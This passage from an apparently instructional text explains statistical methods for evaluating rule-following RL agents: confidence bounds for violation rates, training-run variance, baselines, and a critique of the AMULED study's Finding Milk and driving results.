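An evaluator can get a more reliable interval by counting the episodes that contained any violation. Each episode is then a yes or a no, so the formulas no longer depend on how bad the worst episode might be. This count leaves out severity, so the evaluator still needs the mean.

In the example, the observed share is p̂ = 1/50, or 2%. The simplest formula for its interval, often called the Wald or normal formula, is

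p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ),

which gives −1.9% to 5.9%. If all 50 episodes had been clean, p̂ would be zero, the square root would be zero too, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. The formula uses the observed share to estimate its own uncertainty, so a test without violations appears to be perfectly precise.

The *Wilson interval* corrects this by calculating the uncertainty from each candidate rate. It includes every rate r for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of r:

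|p̂ − r| ≤ 1.96 √( r(1 − r)/n ).

With no violations, p̂ is 0. Squaring both sides and dividing by r gives r ≤ 3.84(1 − r)/50, so r ≤ 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for its tests of rule-following because many of its results were exactly 0% or 100%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* is calculated directly from the probabilities of the possible counts of violating episodes. Its upper limit is the violation rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that count or more. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is often wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain the true rate closer to 95% of the time on average, but less than 95% of the time for some rates.

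| Method | One violating episode in 50 | None in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0% to 7.1% |

For a safety claim, guaranteed coverage is usually worth a wider interval. The two better methods give similar intervals in this example, and both extend to a failure rate of about one in ten, even though only one of the 50 test episodes went wrong.

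### After a clean test

When a test finds no violations, the evaluator mostly wants to know how high the true rate could still be. If the policy violates a rule in a share r of all episodes, each episode is clean with probability 1 − r, and n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − r)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

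For 50 episodes, the one-sided upper bound is 5.8%. It is lower than the 7.1% in the table because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% error at each end, while a one-sided bound puts the full 5% at the upper end. Either is legitimate if the evaluator chooses between them before seeing the results and reports the choice.

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so taking logarithms of the equation gives −nr ≈ ln 0.05 ≈ −3, or r ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers call this shortcut the *rule of three*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For 50 episodes it gives a bound of 6%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* prefers the full formula because it works at any level of confidence. For example, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound of 8.8% for the same 50 episodes.

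In Finding Milk the bound also limits the average harm. The robot can wake at most six babies in an episode, so after 50 clean episodes the upper bound on its average is 6 × 0.058 = 0.35 wakings per episode. This calculation doesn't work in a game without a limit on violations.

The same formula applies to any type of episode that didn't occur. Singh and colleagues trained one agent to tolerate at most one kill per episode in Craftax, and none of its roughly 2,400 episodes included three kills. If these were independent episodes of a single policy, the upper bound on the rate of such episodes would be 0.12%, or about one in 800. But the episodes come from three training runs, so the bound applies at best to the average of those three policies.

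The upper bound on an error rate can change considerably depending on what counts as an independent observation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested how often an evaluation procedure detected an effect where there was none. The procedure made no such errors on 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each set of operating conditions gives 0 errors in 54 and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive, which is sensible when the same components recur.

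### Choosing the number of episodes

An evaluator can also use the bound to decide how many episodes to run. Showing that the violation rate is below a limit L takes n episodes with no violations, where n is the smallest number for which (1 − L)^n is at most 0.05. That is 59 episodes for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for one in 1,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also gets 299 for tests of harmful output from language models.

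These episode counts are enough only if the policy commits no violations during the test. Suppose its true rate is one violation in 10,000 episodes, a tenth of the limit of one in 1,000. It still has a 26% chance of failing a 2,995-episode test by committing at least one violation. A plan that allows one violation needs about 4,740 episodes, but it lowers the same policy's chance of failing to 8%. Both plans have a 5% risk of approving a policy whose violation rate equals the limit.

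Zero violations may also be an unrealistic target. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. By the rule of three, no liver problems among them would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a population anyway, so they added a comparison group. An evaluator who expects some violations from any usable agent has the same reason to compare it with a baseline.

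If the aim is to estimate an average to within a margin h, the interval formula gives

n = (1.96 × s/h)².

For the robot that wakes 0.6 babies per episode, s is 0.49, and reducing the margin from 0.14 to 0.05 would take about 380 episodes. The evaluator needs a preliminary test to estimate s, but if the first 20 episodes happen to contain no violations, s is zero and the formula implies that no further testing is needed. When the metric is a share, the cautious choice is to assume that it is 50%, which makes s largest. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) measured a robot arm's success rate over 95 test episodes for each point on its learning curves, which gives a margin of at most about ten percentage points.

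### Why stopping at a good result is misleading

Running more episodes normally improves an evaluation. But if the evaluator decides whether to run more based on the result so far, for example because they are unhappy with it, the confidence interval calculation has to account for that.

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a policy violates a rule in fewer than 10% of episodes. If the evaluator fixes the number of episodes beforehand, 29 episodes with no violations would be enough, as would 46 with at most one or 61 with at most two. Each of these tests would wrongly pass a policy with a violation rate of exactly 10% less than 5% of the time.

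Now suppose the evaluator starts with 29 episodes, extends the test to 46 if the policy fails, and extends it to 61 if the policy fails again. The policy has a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of passing at the first stage, a 2.5% chance of failing the first and passing the second, and a 1.8% chance of failing both and passing the third. The evaluator therefore has a 9.0% chance of wrongly approving it, almost twice the stated risk, and every further extension adds to that chance. A report that mentions only the final 61 episodes and two violations would look the same as a report of a test whose length was fixed in advance.

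*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* describes the general assumption that nobody steered the analysis towards a particular result. The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of episodes in advance and report the result whatever it is. An evaluator who wants the option of extending the test can divide the 5% risk between the planned stages. With three stages at 1.67% each, the first would need 39 clean episodes, ten more than before, but the overall risk would stay below 5%.

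### The Bayesian alternative

In Bayesian statistics, a 95% *credible interval* does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate. To calculate it, the evaluator starts with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results.

One common choice of prior treats all rates between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. After n clean episodes, the rate then has a 95% probability of being below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is 5.7% for 50 episodes. This is almost the same number as the confidence bound, but it is a probability statement about the rate itself, which is what most people want from a confidence interval. After 50 clean episodes, the same prior gives a probability of 51/101, or about 50%, that the next 50 will all be clean.

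The disadvantage is that the bound depends on the prior. If an evaluator treats earlier experience in a simulator as equivalent to 200 clean episodes, the bound after the same 50 real ones drops from 5.7% to 1.2%. Most of the evidence for the lower bound then comes from the simulator, so anyone who doubts that the simulator resembles the real room has no reason to accept that bound. A Bayesian evaluator should therefore publish the prior and show how the result changes under other priors.

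Kaur avoids a full prior by comparing two violation rates, a higher rate p and a lower rate q. A clean test, meaning n episodes without a violation, multiplies the odds of p against q by ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^n. With 50 episodes and rates of 10% and 1%, this factor is 0.009, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. With rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the factor is 0.98 after 50 episodes and still 0.77 after 520 prompts, the test size in Kaur's example. A clean test of modest size is therefore useful evidence against frequent violations but gives almost no evidence about rare ones.

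Stopping early or late doesn't change how a Bayesian calculates the result, as long as the evaluator reports every episode. But it can change how often bad policies pass, so an evaluator who has promised to keep that risk below 5% has to plan the stopping rule whether or not the analysis is Bayesian.

### Errors that no interval covers

All these calculations assume that the log is correct and that the tested episodes resemble the ones that matter. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical guarantees about AI agents, warns that audits don't test such assumptions and that changing them can alter a guarantee substantially. It recommends printing the assumptions next to the results.

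Missed violations weaken the bound from a clean test. If the detector misses the violations in 20% of violating episodes, 50 clean logs put an upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of *detected* violations and 5.8%/0.8 = 7.3% on the true rate. If the detector's miss rate is unknown, the test gives no bound on the true rate. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

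Missing episodes cause a similar problem. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* left out trials in which its automated judge couldn't identify the agent's recommendation. This removed 0.18% of the trials for one model and 12.7% for another, while the intervals for each model's overall compliance were only 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points wide. For the second model, how the researchers treat the missing trials could affect the compliance estimate more than sampling error does.

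Unrepresentative start states can cause the largest errors. Suppose the robot completes 50 clean episodes in ordinary rooms, but 10% of the rooms where it will work have a cot in the doorway. The 5.8% bound applies only to the ordinary rooms. In the worst case, the robot wakes a baby in every room with a blocked doorway, so the bound on its overall rate is 0.9 × 5.8% + 10% = 15.2%. Extending the test to 2,995 clean episodes in ordinary rooms would lower this only to 10.1%, but a few episodes with a cot in the doorway could reveal the problem.

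## Should the episodes or the training runs be repeated?

The randomness of a training run affects every episode of the resulting policy, so running more episodes doesn't average it out. The episodes are therefore good evidence about that policy but much weaker evidence about the method that produced it.

Patterson and colleagues compare the problem to studying rats in a maze. A researcher who wants to know how quickly a subspecies learns has to test many rats, since any single rat may be unusually fit or lazy. Each rat corresponds to one agent, and the subspecies to a learning algorithm with all its settings fixed. Agents trained with the same algorithm differ because their neural networks usually start from random weights and because each agent then learns from different experiences, which depend on chance events and its own choices. Agarwal and colleagues point out that some software gives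 slightly different results each time it runs on a graphics processor, so even reusing a random seed may not reproduce a policy exactly.

Patterson and colleagues trained a single agent on a simple maze, and by the end it reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, which is close to optimal. They then trained 30 agents with the same algorithm and found a large gap between the best and the worst. Someone who had seen only the first agent could not have known how typical it was.

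### Two sources of variance

Suppose an evaluator trains R policies and tests each one in E episodes. The *grand mean* is the average of all R × E results. The number of violations in episode e of run r can be written as

y_re = μ + b_r + w_re,

where μ is the method's true average over all the policies it could produce, b_r is the difference between policy r's own average and μ, and w_re is the difference between this episode and policy r's average. The standard deviation of b_r is the between-run standard deviation, σ_b, and that of w_re is the within-run standard deviation, σ_w.

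Averaging the E episodes of one policy reduces the variance of the w part to σ_w²/E. It doesn't change the b part, which is the same in every episode, so the policy's observed average has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/E. The R training runs are independent, so averaging over them divides this by R:

variance of the grand mean = σ_b²/R + σ_w²/(R·E).

More episodes per policy reduce only the second term, while more training runs reduce both.

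Suppose an experiment has three runs of 800 episodes each, roughly the design of the Craftax study by Singh and colleagues. With invented standard deviations of 0.5 violations between runs and 1 within a run, the standard error of the grand mean is √(0.25/3 + 1/2,400) = 0.29.

Treating all 2,400 episodes as independent would give a much smaller standard error. The standard deviation of a single episode from a randomly chosen policy is √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12, so the standard error would be 1.12/√2,400 = 0.023. A 95% confidence interval based on it would contain the method's true average only about 12% of the time.

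The same 2,400 episodes are far more informative when they come from more policies. The table uses the t multiplier for the number of runs, which is 4.30 for three runs and 2.05 for 30.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 0.50 | cannot be calculated |
| 3 | 800 | 0.29 | ± 1.25 |
| 10 | 240 | 0.16 | ± 0.36 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.094 | ± 0.19 |
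| 2,400 | 1 | 0.023 | ± 0.045 |

With 30 runs, the interval is less than a sixth as wide as with three. The mistaken figure of 0.023 appears in the last row because it would be correct if the evaluator had trained 2,400 policies and tested each once.

Testing the same three policies in more episodes, no matter how many, would lower the standard error from 0.2894 to no less than 0.2887. Testing 15 policies in one episode each would give about the same standard error as testing three policies in 800 episodes each, and a narrower interval (± 0.62), because the t multiplier is smaller.

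### Analysing and planning the runs

Evaluators can get a valid interval without estimating the two variances separately if they average each policy's results over its episodes and apply the t formula to those averages, with n equal to the number of training runs. If three policies wake an average of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 babies per episode, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the interval is 0.6 ± 4.30 × 0.4/√3, or −0.39 to 1.59. The negative lower end is impossible and the interval is too wide to be of much use, but its width reflects how uncertain the mean is after only three training runs.

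Separate estimates are useful for planning the next experiment. If one training run costs as much as C test episodes, the number of episodes per run that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

E = (σ_w/σ_b) × √C.

Dubey and colleagues trained their base robot for 500,000 steps, equivalent to about 36,000 episodes of 14 steps. With the standard deviations used above, the best E is 2 × √36,000, or about 380 test episodes per robot. Testing would then take only about 1% of all the steps, leaving the rest for training more robots. This calculation ignores the t multiplier, which falls as runs are added. That is another reason to add runs when there are only a few.

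The usual excuse for having few runs is that training takes too much computing time. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of processor time. That excuse is weaker for a small grid world. Wu and Lin averaged their original milk experiment over at least 150 runs, although their learning algorithm was much simpler than current ones.

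### What three seeds can show

The MoralityGym and Craftax studies both used three training seeds. A standard deviation calculated from so few runs is very uncertain. If the policies' averages are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times that value. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. Three policies that behave almost identically are therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

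Rare bad policies are an even bigger problem. Suppose none of R trained policies is harmful. The formula for a clean test also works when each observation is a policy, so the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful policies is 1 − 0.05^(1/R). That is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 9.5% for 30. With roughly 2,400 episodes, Singh and colleagues can rule out frequent violations by the three policies they tested, but three good policies are too few to rule out that the method produces harmful ones in half of its training runs.

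### Bootstrapping over runs

The bootstrap also has to account for both sources of variance. An evaluator should resample whole training runs with replacement, keeping each run's episodes together. Resampling the 2,400 episodes individually would treat them as independent and repeat the error described above.

Resampling whole runs doesn't solve the problem of having only three. Three runs with different averages can be resampled in 27 equally likely ways, one of which picks the lowest run three times. The probability of that is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% interval is the lowest run's average and, by the same reasoning, the upper end is the highest run's average.

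The range of three runs is a poor 95% confidence interval because it contains the method's true median only 75% of the time. It misses the median whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. If the distribution is symmetrical, the same is true of the mean. Singh and colleagues shade this kind of range, across three seeds, in their plot of training returns.

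Agarwal and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. They trained an algorithm called DER 200 times, repeatedly drew small sets of runs, and checked how often the interval from each set contained the score based on all 200. Intervals from three runs were too narrow, and the researchers suggest that evaluators may need to set the nominal level above 95% to get 95% coverage. Raising the level can work with 26 games because the resampling combines different runs from different games. It doesn't work with three runs on a single task, because no resampled average can lie outside the range of those runs.

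### How many runs are enough?

No single number of runs is enough for every experiment, but experiments with hundreds of runs show how unreliable small ones can be. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games and scored each run by its average return over 100 test episodes. Earlier papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs. When they drew smaller sets from their 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues found that the median score across games became stable only with 50 to 100 runs. It took about 25 runs to detect a true improvement of 25%, and 100 to detect one of 10%. Even with 100 runs in each set, two sets from the same algorithm could differ by as much as 20%.

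Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied the same problem with simpler tasks and far more data. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks and treated the resulting scores as the true ones. They drew 1,000 small datasets of each size and counted how often bootstrap intervals missed the true scores. They recommend at least 100 seeds for each algorithm on each task, although one caption gives a minimum of 10, 50 or 100, depending on how the evaluator weights the tasks and baselines. At 100 seeds, the intervals were still 0.15 to 0.18 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1.

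These numbers don't carry over directly to Finding Milk. Jordan and colleagues wanted all their intervals to be correct at once, so they divided the permitted 5% error among all 112 pairings of algorithm and task. Each interval therefore depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, which the bootstrap needs a lot of data to estimate. An evaluator with one method and one task can manage with fewer runs. The number needed depends on the between-run standard deviation, which may be larger or smaller for moral violations than for game scores.

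Researchers have discussed this problem since at least 2018, when Henderson and colleagues wrote about reproducibility and Colas and colleagues wrote about statistical analysis. Jordan and colleagues cite both papers and observe that few researchers have adopted the more rigorous and computationally demanding practices proposed since then. They estimate that bringing typical studies with one to five seeds up to standard would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. Since most teams don't have that much computing power, they argue that researchers should rely less on ranking algorithms and do more controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. With an ethical agent, researchers could move one sleeping baby into the robot's path and check whether the robot changes its route. Such an experiment still needs several training runs to support a claim about the method, but a large and consistent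 effect may take fewer runs to detect than a small difference in average scores.

### Should the worst runs be left out?

Agarwal and colleagues propose another way to cope with few runs, which is to replace the mean with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the scores left after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. In their Atari data, the interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals than the median, and a few extreme scores had little influence on it.

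The interquartile mean is unsuitable for a harm score because it discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Suppose a method produces 20 policies, of which 16 wake 0.2 babies per episode on average and four wake all six every time. The mean is 1.36, but the interquartile mean is 0.2 because all four harmful policies are in the discarded top quarter. If a second method's 20 policies each wake 0.5 babies per episode on average, its mean and interquartile mean are both 0.5. The interquartile mean therefore ranks the first method as better, even though a fifth of its policies wake every baby.

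Defenders of the interquartile mean can reply that it suits the primary goal, which is closer to what Agarwal and colleagues designed it for. Suppose 19 policies reach the milk in 14 steps and one gets stuck against a wall until the evaluator stops the episode at 1,000 steps. The mean is 63 steps, which describes none of the policies and would nearly double if the limit were 2,000. The interquartile mean is 14, which is what a user can normally expect. This is a good argument as long as the evaluator also reports that one policy in 20 never reached the milk. It doesn't extend to the four harmful policies, because waking six babies is a real outcome and its size doesn't depend on an arbitrary time limit.

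Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean for measuring performance in general, because someone who wants an algorithm that works reliably needs a metric that includes the worst results. The interquartile mean has narrower confidence intervals, but it describes only the middle half of the results, so it can't replace an estimate of the average harm.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend *performance profiles*, which show the share of runs that score above each possible value. These work well for harm because they make the harmful policies visible. In the example, 20% of the first method's policies wake more than one baby per episode, compared with none of the second method's. The 20% is a rough estimate because it comes from only four policies out of 20, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 6% to 44%.

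Evaluators can also drop bad runs less openly, by deciding that training "failed" and starting again. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers often exclude rats that perform badly, which they began doing after identifying genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify excluding runs, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution. If an evaluator excludes an ethical agent's run, the report should give the reason and the number of violations the agent committed in that run.

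### The 50 replicates in Finding Milk

Dubey and colleagues ran 50 replicates, more than in the three-seed studies, but the replicates could be 50 separately trained policies or 50 episodes of one policy.

Judging by the published percentages, each result is very likely based on 50 episodes, one per replicate. A robot trained on simulated human feedback soothed an average of 3.0 crying babies per episode, and the AMULED robot, trained on moral feedback from a language model, soothed 63.1% more. Totals of 149 and 243 babies over 50 episodes would give these figures (243/149 = 1.631). Every other percentage for crying babies in the same table also matches a whole number of babies divided by 149.

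If each replicate was a separately trained policy tested once, the ordinary standard error is correct for the method, because the 50 results vary both between policies and between episodes. If one policy played all 50 episodes, the standard error applies only to that policy. The article mentions different seeds for each run, which favours the first reading, but a seed can also control a trained policy's random moves, and the article doesn't specify how the seeds were used.

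Readers can't tell from the error bars whether an evaluation tested many policies once each or one policy many times. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, 50 policies tested once each would have a standard error of √(1.25/50) = 0.16, and one policy tested 50 times would appear to have a standard error of 1/√50 = 0.14. But as an estimate of the method's average, the single policy's result would have a real standard error of √(0.25 + 1/50) = 0.52, and a 95% interval calculated from the apparent standard error would contain that average only about 42% of the time.

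Even 50 separate training runs might not be fully independent. AMULED starts with a base policy that has learned only to reach the milk, copies it, and trains the copy further on the moral feedback. If all 50 copies came from the same base policy, they share the luck of that first training run. The second stage of training also penalizes the copy for departing from the base policy, which would help to preserve any peculiarities they share. To measure the whole method, each replicate needs its own base policy. With B base policies, F further training runs from each and E episodes per final policy, the variance of the grand mean becomes

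σ_base²/B + σ_further²/(B·F) + σ_w²/(B·F·E).

If B is 1, the first term stays the same however large F and E are.

Testing each policy only once is an efficient way to estimate the method's average, but a single episode can't show whether a robot that woke a baby does so every time or was unlucky once. Twenty test episodes per policy would take little computation compared with training and would help distinguish these cases. A table with one row per policy, giving its seeds and its average on each goal, would also show readers exactly what the researchers repeated.

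### When one policy is enough

Repeating the training is unnecessary if the question is about a particular policy. Suppose a hospital plans to install the same trained policy in a hundred robots. The policies that other seeds would have produced don't affect its patients, so the evaluator should use the whole budget to test the chosen policy in as many different rooms as possible. If the within-run standard deviation is 1, then 2,400 independent episodes give a standard error of 0.02, which is the right figure for a single policy. If each hospital were going to train its own robot, the evaluator would need many training runs instead.

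Developers who train many policies and install the best one have to test it again on new episodes. Suppose 30 policies all wake 0.6 babies per episode on average, and the developer tests each for 50 episodes. If the standard error of each score is 0.14, the lowest of the 30 scores will typically be about two standard errors below the true average, at roughly 0.3. The chosen policy then appears to wake half as many babies as it really does. Testing it on new episodes removes this bias.

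Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of selection had distorted published comparisons. Most papers on the Atari benchmark report the score at the end of training, but the published results for an algorithm called CURL used maximum scores. CURL had been reported as better than an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published results.

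If a software update retrains the hospital's robots, the earlier episodes also become outdated, because they describe a policy that is no longer in use. A hospital that expects frequent updates therefore needs to know how reliably the training method produces good policies, as well as how the current policy behaves. If each robot keeps learning after installation, the hundred robots gradually develop different policies, so testing one of them is no longer enough.

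## Which baselines make the comparison fair?

A robot that wakes 0.6 sleeping babies per episode may be careful or careless, depending on how many babies other robots wake in the same room. A *baseline* is an agent run under the same conditions for comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats baselines as experimental controls and warns that a weak baseline can make a mediocre method look strong, while an unfair one can make a good method look weak.

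### Agents with no moral training

A random agent picks each action with equal probability, so its score shows how undirected behaviour performs. Its moral score depends on the time limit. In Finding Milk, a random robot would take about 350 steps on average to reach the milk, if bumping into a wall wastes a step, and on the way it would cross much of the room and meet most of the babies. If every episode stopped after 20 steps, it would almost never reach the milk, but it would also wake few babies.

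An agent that does nothing is an even simpler baseline. A robot that stays in its corner without waking or soothing anyone gets a perfect score if the evaluation consists only of prohibitions.

An agent trained only on the task reward shows whether the task gives an agent any reason to misbehave. If a robot trained this way never wakes a baby, we can't credit moral training when a morally trained robot in the same room doesn't wake one either. This baseline also shows how much good an agent does by accident, which a moral method has to exceed.

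### Agents that are given the rules

With a hand-written moral reward, the designer adds or subtracts fixed points for each morally relevant event. An agent trained on this reward shows how well the learner can do when someone has already written down the rules. Its score may not be the highest possible, because the designer may have chosen poor weights or the learner may not have found the best policy. On a small grid, searching all routes could find the highest possible score, but the search would need a full map of the room, which the robot doesn't have.

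Choosing the weights is difficult, and constrained learners avoid it. The designer sets a violation budget, d, and the algorithm tries to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the policy's expected return and J_C is its expected total cost from violations. The two standard algorithms are PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

PPO-Lagrangian builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. It subtracts λ points from the reward for each unit of cost and adjusts λ as training proceeds:

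λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the budget is 0.5 wakings per episode and η is 0.1. While the robot wakes 2.0 babies per episode, λ rises by 0.15 at each update. If the average later drops to 0.3, λ falls by 0.02 per update and the robot can pay more attention to the milk.

CPO uses no such penalty. At each update, it considers only policies close to the current one and estimates how each would change the return and the cost. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. If the current policy is over budget, CPO reduces the cost first.

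Constrained learners are the standard baselines for a new ethical method because they are freely available and need only a log of violations. Their limit on violations applies to the average over episodes, so single episodes can exceed it.

### Human conduct and ablations

Human conduct can serve as a reference, but "human" baselines differ in how they are produced. An evaluator can record how people perform the task, or train an agent on people's feedback and test that agent, which may behave worse than the people themselves. Some researchers replace the people with programs that follow written rules. This baseline depends on those rules and provides no independent evidence about human morality.

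An *ablation* removes or replaces one component of a method and trains the agent again. If the score hardly changes, that component wasn't responsible for the result.

### How AMULED uses a language model

Dubey and colleagues designed AMULED as an alternative to hand-written moral rewards. AMULED uses PPO to fine-tune, or train further, a copy of its task-only base policy on a different reward:

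reward = −λ_KL × D_KL(π_feedback ‖ π_base) + moral score of the chosen action.

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the copy gives every action the same probability as the base policy, and it grows as the two diverge. The original reward for reaching the milk is gone, so the robot's only incentives to head for the milk are the penalty for departing from the base policy and any moral score it earns for moving towards the milk.

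The moral score comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The researchers describe the robot's situation to it in words and ask it to reason from one of five ethical approaches: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care or social justice ethics. For each of the four moves, it returns a probability that represents how strongly that approach favours the move.

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how AMULED combines the five answers. AMULED gives less weight to approaches whose probabilities are far from those of the others, and more weight to approaches that spread their probability over several moves. It then combines the weighted average with itself four times using Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence. Because each probability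 belongs to a single move, this is equivalent to raising the averages to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to 1. This turns a mild preference into a strong one. For example, averages of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.001.

The technique comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors and an outlier may come from a faulty one. When the technique is applied to ethical theories, the outlier may be the only theory that correctly classifies an act as wrong.

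### AMULED in Finding Milk

The table gives the average results per episode for AMULED, its baselines and some of its ablations.

| Agent | Steps to milk | Crying babies soothed (of 5) | Sleeping babies woken (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Hand-written moral reward | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Simulated-human feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| AMULED with care ethics only | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
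| AMULED with a plain average of the five approaches | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Language model told only to be "a moral agent" | 15.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

AMULED's robot woke far fewer babies than the task-only robot and took almost no extra steps. It also soothed more crying babies, but this improvement was smaller because the task-only robot already soothed four out of five.

The 63.1% gain in crying babies soothed and the abstract's 60.3% reduction in wakings are both relative to the agent trained on simulated-human feedback. Compared with the task-only agent, AMULED soothed about 21% more crying babies and woke about 85% fewer sleeping ones, so using the simulated-human baseline makes the soothing result look better and the waking result look worse. The abstract also reports a 5.1% increase in path length, but the table shows that AMULED's path was 5.1% shorter than the simulated-human agent's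 and about 1.3% longer than the task-only agent's.

Simulated-human feedback is a weak baseline here. Dubey and colleagues generated it without human participants, using policies that follow ethical rules with some randomness. The agent trained on it soothed fewer crying babies than the agent with no moral signal. They still treat these rules as a proxy for ground truth when judging whether AMULED behaves ethically. They acknowledge that this is a technical check and leave comparison with real human judgement to future work.

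The hand-written reward gave the robot one point for each crying baby and took one away for each sleeping baby. It outperformed AMULED on all three measures. The 0.0 is rounded, and judging by the published percentages, the robot woke one baby in 50 episodes. Dubey and colleagues attribute AMULED's errors partly to poor spatial reasoning. GPT-4o-mini sometimes correctly identified a sleeping baby to the right and classed disturbing it as wrong, but still recommended going right because the milk was that way, even when going up would have been just as quick.

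Given the near-perfect score, the researchers almost certainly chose a layout, or a few layouts, in which the goals don't conflict. If the five crying babies were placed at random, a 14-step route could pass through all of them in only about 2.5% of layouts. The researchers also seem to have put many babies in the robot's way. A shortest route through a random layout would pass about 1.0 crying and 1.3 sleeping babies on average, whereas the task-only robot passed 4.0 and 3.8. The room is therefore a good test of whether a robot resists temptation, but not of how it handles trade-offs.

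Care ethics alone did at least as well on every measure as the five ethical approaches combined, so the ablations don't show that this task needs all five. How AMULED combines the approaches did matter, because a plain average produced more than twice as many wakings. With the instruction to be "a moral agent", the robot did worse on both moral sub-goals than with any of the five approaches.

### AMULED in Driving and Rescuing

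The driving task does involve trade-offs, so the baselines are more informative.

| Agent | Collisions | Lane changes | People rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Hand-written moral reward | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| Simulated-human feedback | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| AMULED | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
| AMULED with consequentialist ethics only | 8.7 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| AMULED with a plain average of the five approaches | 2.0 | 33.6 | 12.2 |

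AMULED had half as many collisions as the simulated-human agent and rescued more people, but it changed lanes slightly more often. Compared with the task-only agent, it rescued 7.7 more people but had twice as many collisions, and avoiding collisions is the primary goal. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many rescues justify a collision. In the paper's text, AMULED's rescues are 2.4% below those of the agent with the hand-written reward, but the table shows 13.6 against 19.1, which is 29% fewer.

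The agent trained with the hand-written reward did badly on collisions and lane changes, and Dubey and colleagues take this as evidence that such rewards are hard to design for complex tasks. They gave the agent 400 points per rescue and 20 points for each step in which it stayed in its lane. One rescue therefore made up for 20 lane changes, so swerving constantly to reach people was a sensible response to the reward. The experiment shows that these weights were poor, but the researchers would have to try others, such as 100 points per rescue, to show that hand-written rewards do worse in general.

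A constrained learner would have been a natural baseline, because the problem was finding the right weights. It could have been trained to rescue as many people as possible while averaging no more than two collisions per episode, which is AMULED's rate. If it had rescued more than 13.6 people, the language model's feedback would have had no advantage on these two measures. The study includes neither a constrained learner nor a random agent.

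The consequentialist version shows how inaction can look good on one measure. Dubey and colleagues describe it as favouring inaction, and it changed lanes less than any other agent they tested. But staying in lane can cause a crash when a slower car is ahead, and this version crashed 8.7 times per episode.

### When a random agent beats a trained one

Rosen and colleagues tested a wider set of baselines in MoralityGym. They compared a random agent with PPO trained on the task reward alone, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, and "PPO Shaped", which subtracts a moral cost from the task reward. The last three all learned from the same moral cost. The moral score runs from 0 to 1, and the highest-ranked norm determines nearly all of it. The table shows four of the 14 published comparisons.

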